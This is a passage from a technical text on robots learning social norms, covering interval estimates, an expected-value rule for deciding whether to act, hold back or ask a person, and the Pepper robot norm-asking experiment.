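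Their method does not begin with a starting estimate, unlike partial pooling, which begins with a class average. This is a drawback for transfer, because a transferred norm is a starting estimate. A designer can work around this by entering the transferred norm as one more report with a small weight. If a language model predicts that phoning in the corridor is fine, the robot would start with the interval [0.20, 1.00], and a few ushers' answers would soon outweigh the prediction.

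The test also shows that a robot can become more confident in a wrong estimate when it is unsure which room it is in. Two simulated agents moved from the library into the boardroom. The first always knew which room it was in. The second was unsure near the threshold, so it counted what it observed there towards both rooms. Since everyone accepted talking in the boardroom, the second agent ended with an interval of [0.57, 0.78] for talking in the library, which is narrower than the first agent's and excludes the true figure of 0.42. It also acquired an interval of [0.29, 0.89] for drinking in the library, although it had no library data on drinking. The first agent correctly stayed at [0, 1].

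### Act, hold back or ask

To choose between its options, a robot needs the probability that the act is allowed (p), the value of the act if it is allowed (V), the loss from a violation (L), and the burden of asking (k). A designer can estimate p from a transferred rating and its typical error, which would be measured by testing predictions on held-out settings. Suppose the predicted rating is 5.3 on the 0–9 scale, anything above 4.5 counts as acceptable, and predictions miss by about 1.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, p is about 0.7.

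The expected values are

- acting: pV − (1 − p)L
- holding back: 0
- asking, then acting only after a yes: pV − k

With p = 0.7, V = 1, L = 5 and k = 0.2, acting has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 and asking has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. So the robot should ask, even though the act is probably fine. The table shows the results for other values of L. The last column is for a person who gives the right answer nine times out of ten.

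| Cost of a violation (L) | Act | Hold back | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 5 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 20 | −5.30 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

When a violation would do little harm, the robot should act without asking. In general, acting is better than asking when the expected harm of a violation, (1 − p)L, is less than the nuisance of asking, k. When a violation would do great harm, one fallible answer isn't enough, and the robot should hold back. It could also ask a second person after a first yes. If the two people make mistakes independently, this raises the value of asking at L = 20 from −0.17 to about 0.18.

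At L = 5, the rule has the robot ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.96, which would be most of the time in an unsurveyed setting. The penalty for asking therefore can't stay at 0.2. If people are losing patience and the tenth question of the morning carries a penalty of 0.8, asking is worth −0.1 at p = 0.7, and the robot should neither ask nor act. The robot can also reuse an answer. If it will face the same choice on ten trips, one question is worth 10 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 6.8. It could also learn by trying the act once, but only if someone tells it when the act is wrong, and bystanders may keep quiet.

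When nobody is there to ask, the robot can work out the value of acting at both ends of its interval. Take [0.43, 0.84] from the courthouse corridor. If the penalty for a violation is 0.5, the value of acting is between 0.15 and 0.76, so the robot can go ahead. If the penalty is 2, the value runs from −0.71 to 0.52, and the choice depends on whether the robot uses the cautious lower end or the permissive upper end. For an act the robot knows nothing about, with an interval of [0, 1], the lower end gives residual prohibition and the upper end gives natural liberty. A designer can therefore set one rule for both missing and doubtful norms, using the lower end for acts that are hard to undo and the upper end for trivial ones.

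The calculation treats the norm as a fact that the robot can find out, but when people are divided, there may be no such fact. In the library data, 42% accepted talking, so asking one more person would only reveal that person's view. In such cases, the robot should ask the people its act would affect, or someone with authority over the place, rather than whoever is nearest.

### A robot that asked

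Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tested an early version of this on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State campus. In each place, Pepper looked around with its camera and either named the type of place or reported that it didn't know the type. The experimenter then typed the correct label. Pepper was right in four of the five places whose type was new to it and in four of the five whose type it had already learned.

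Next, Pepper asked up to three yes/no questions about whether it was allowed to do something there. It chose the actions to ask about at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Ayub and Wagner set the limit of three arbitrarily, to avoid annoying people. Three questions took about ten seconds.

Pepper stored the answers as Dempster-Shafer intervals, but it treated a single answer as certain. A first yes gave [1, 1] and a first no gave [0, 0], whereas the rule of Sarathy and colleagues would keep the interval wide after one answer. A conflicting answer later widened Pepper's interval, for example to [0, 0.5] for talking quietly in a library. A wide interval therefore meant that people had disagreed, whereas in the original method it meant that there was little evidence. A robot that asks only about wide intervals would never check a norm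 it had learned from one mistaken person.

Thirty questions were enough to cover six actions in each of five types of place only if Pepper never repeated one. It ended up with 24 norms and 6 gaps, and 6 of the 24 norms had received conflicting answers. If it used all thirty questions, every question it repeated in a second place of the same type got a different answer from the first. This is weak evidence that norms vary from one library or classroom to another, because the experimenter typed all the answers and based them on earlier norm studies. One answer was that being quiet isn't allowed in a library, which probably reflects the oddness of asking permission to be quiet more than the norms of libraries.

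The experiment shows that a robot can collect norms by asking within a reasonable time. It doesn't show that the norms help, because Ayub and Wagner left acting on them to future work. Choosing questions at random was also inefficient. Pepper asked questions about listening in a bathroom but never found out whether it could walk around a classroom, which it would need to do nearly every time it went there.

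### Where to spend the next survey

A designer with money for more ratings has a similar choice to make, and the decision rule can help her with it. If a survey settles whether an act is allowed, the robot can do it when it is allowed and avoid it when it isn't, which is worth pV. Without the survey, it gets the better of acting and holding back. The difference, which is the gain from the survey on each occasion, is

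gain = the smaller of pV and (1 − p)L

She can multiply this by how often the robot will face the choice. In these invented cases, V is always 1.

| Act | p | L | Without a survey, the robot | Gain per occasion | Occasions a year | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting visitors at a museum entrance | 0.60 | 0.5 | Acts | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Waiting beside a courtroom door | 0.50 | 2 | Holds back | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
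| Moving a bag left in a clinic corridor | 0.95 | 15 | Acts | 0.75 | 100 | 75 |
| Filming a clinic waiting room | 0.10 | 50 | Holds back | 0.10 | 500 | 50 |

The museum greeting ranks first because the robot does it so often, though each mistake is minor. Checking the prediction about the bag is worth more per occasion than checking any other act in the table, even though the prediction is 95% certain, because the robot would otherwise act and a mistake would be serious. Filming has the highest penalty for a violation and the lowest gain. Raising the penalty from 50 to 500 wouldn't change the gain, because the robot already refrains and the survey could only show that filming is acceptable.

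These gains assume that people will agree when the designer asks them. If the interval is wide, more ratings may settle the matter. If it is narrow and centred near 0.5, the designer knows that people are divided, and further ratings will mostly confirm it. She would do better to spend her money on another cell, and the robot can ask the people in the room.

A survey of whole settings should probably begin by estimating the overall strictness of many settings. The number of ratings needed to fill one column of the American grid would be enough to estimate strictness for 40 settings. An error in a setting's strictness shifts every prediction for that setting in the same direction, so these ratings correct many cells at once. The designer can then recalculate p for each cell and collect more ratings where the gain is largest. If two settings offer similar gains, she should choose the one that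 resembles more of the other places the robot will enter, because she can use its ratings for those places too.

The gain formula also misses some errors. If a method wrongly gives a low-stakes act a p close to 1, the gain is close to zero, so the designer will never choose that cell. Using perhaps a tenth of the ratings on cells chosen at random would expose some of these errors. It would also let her check how often acts with a stated probability of 0.95 turn out to be acceptable, which matters because every number in the table depends on the accuracy of these probabilities.
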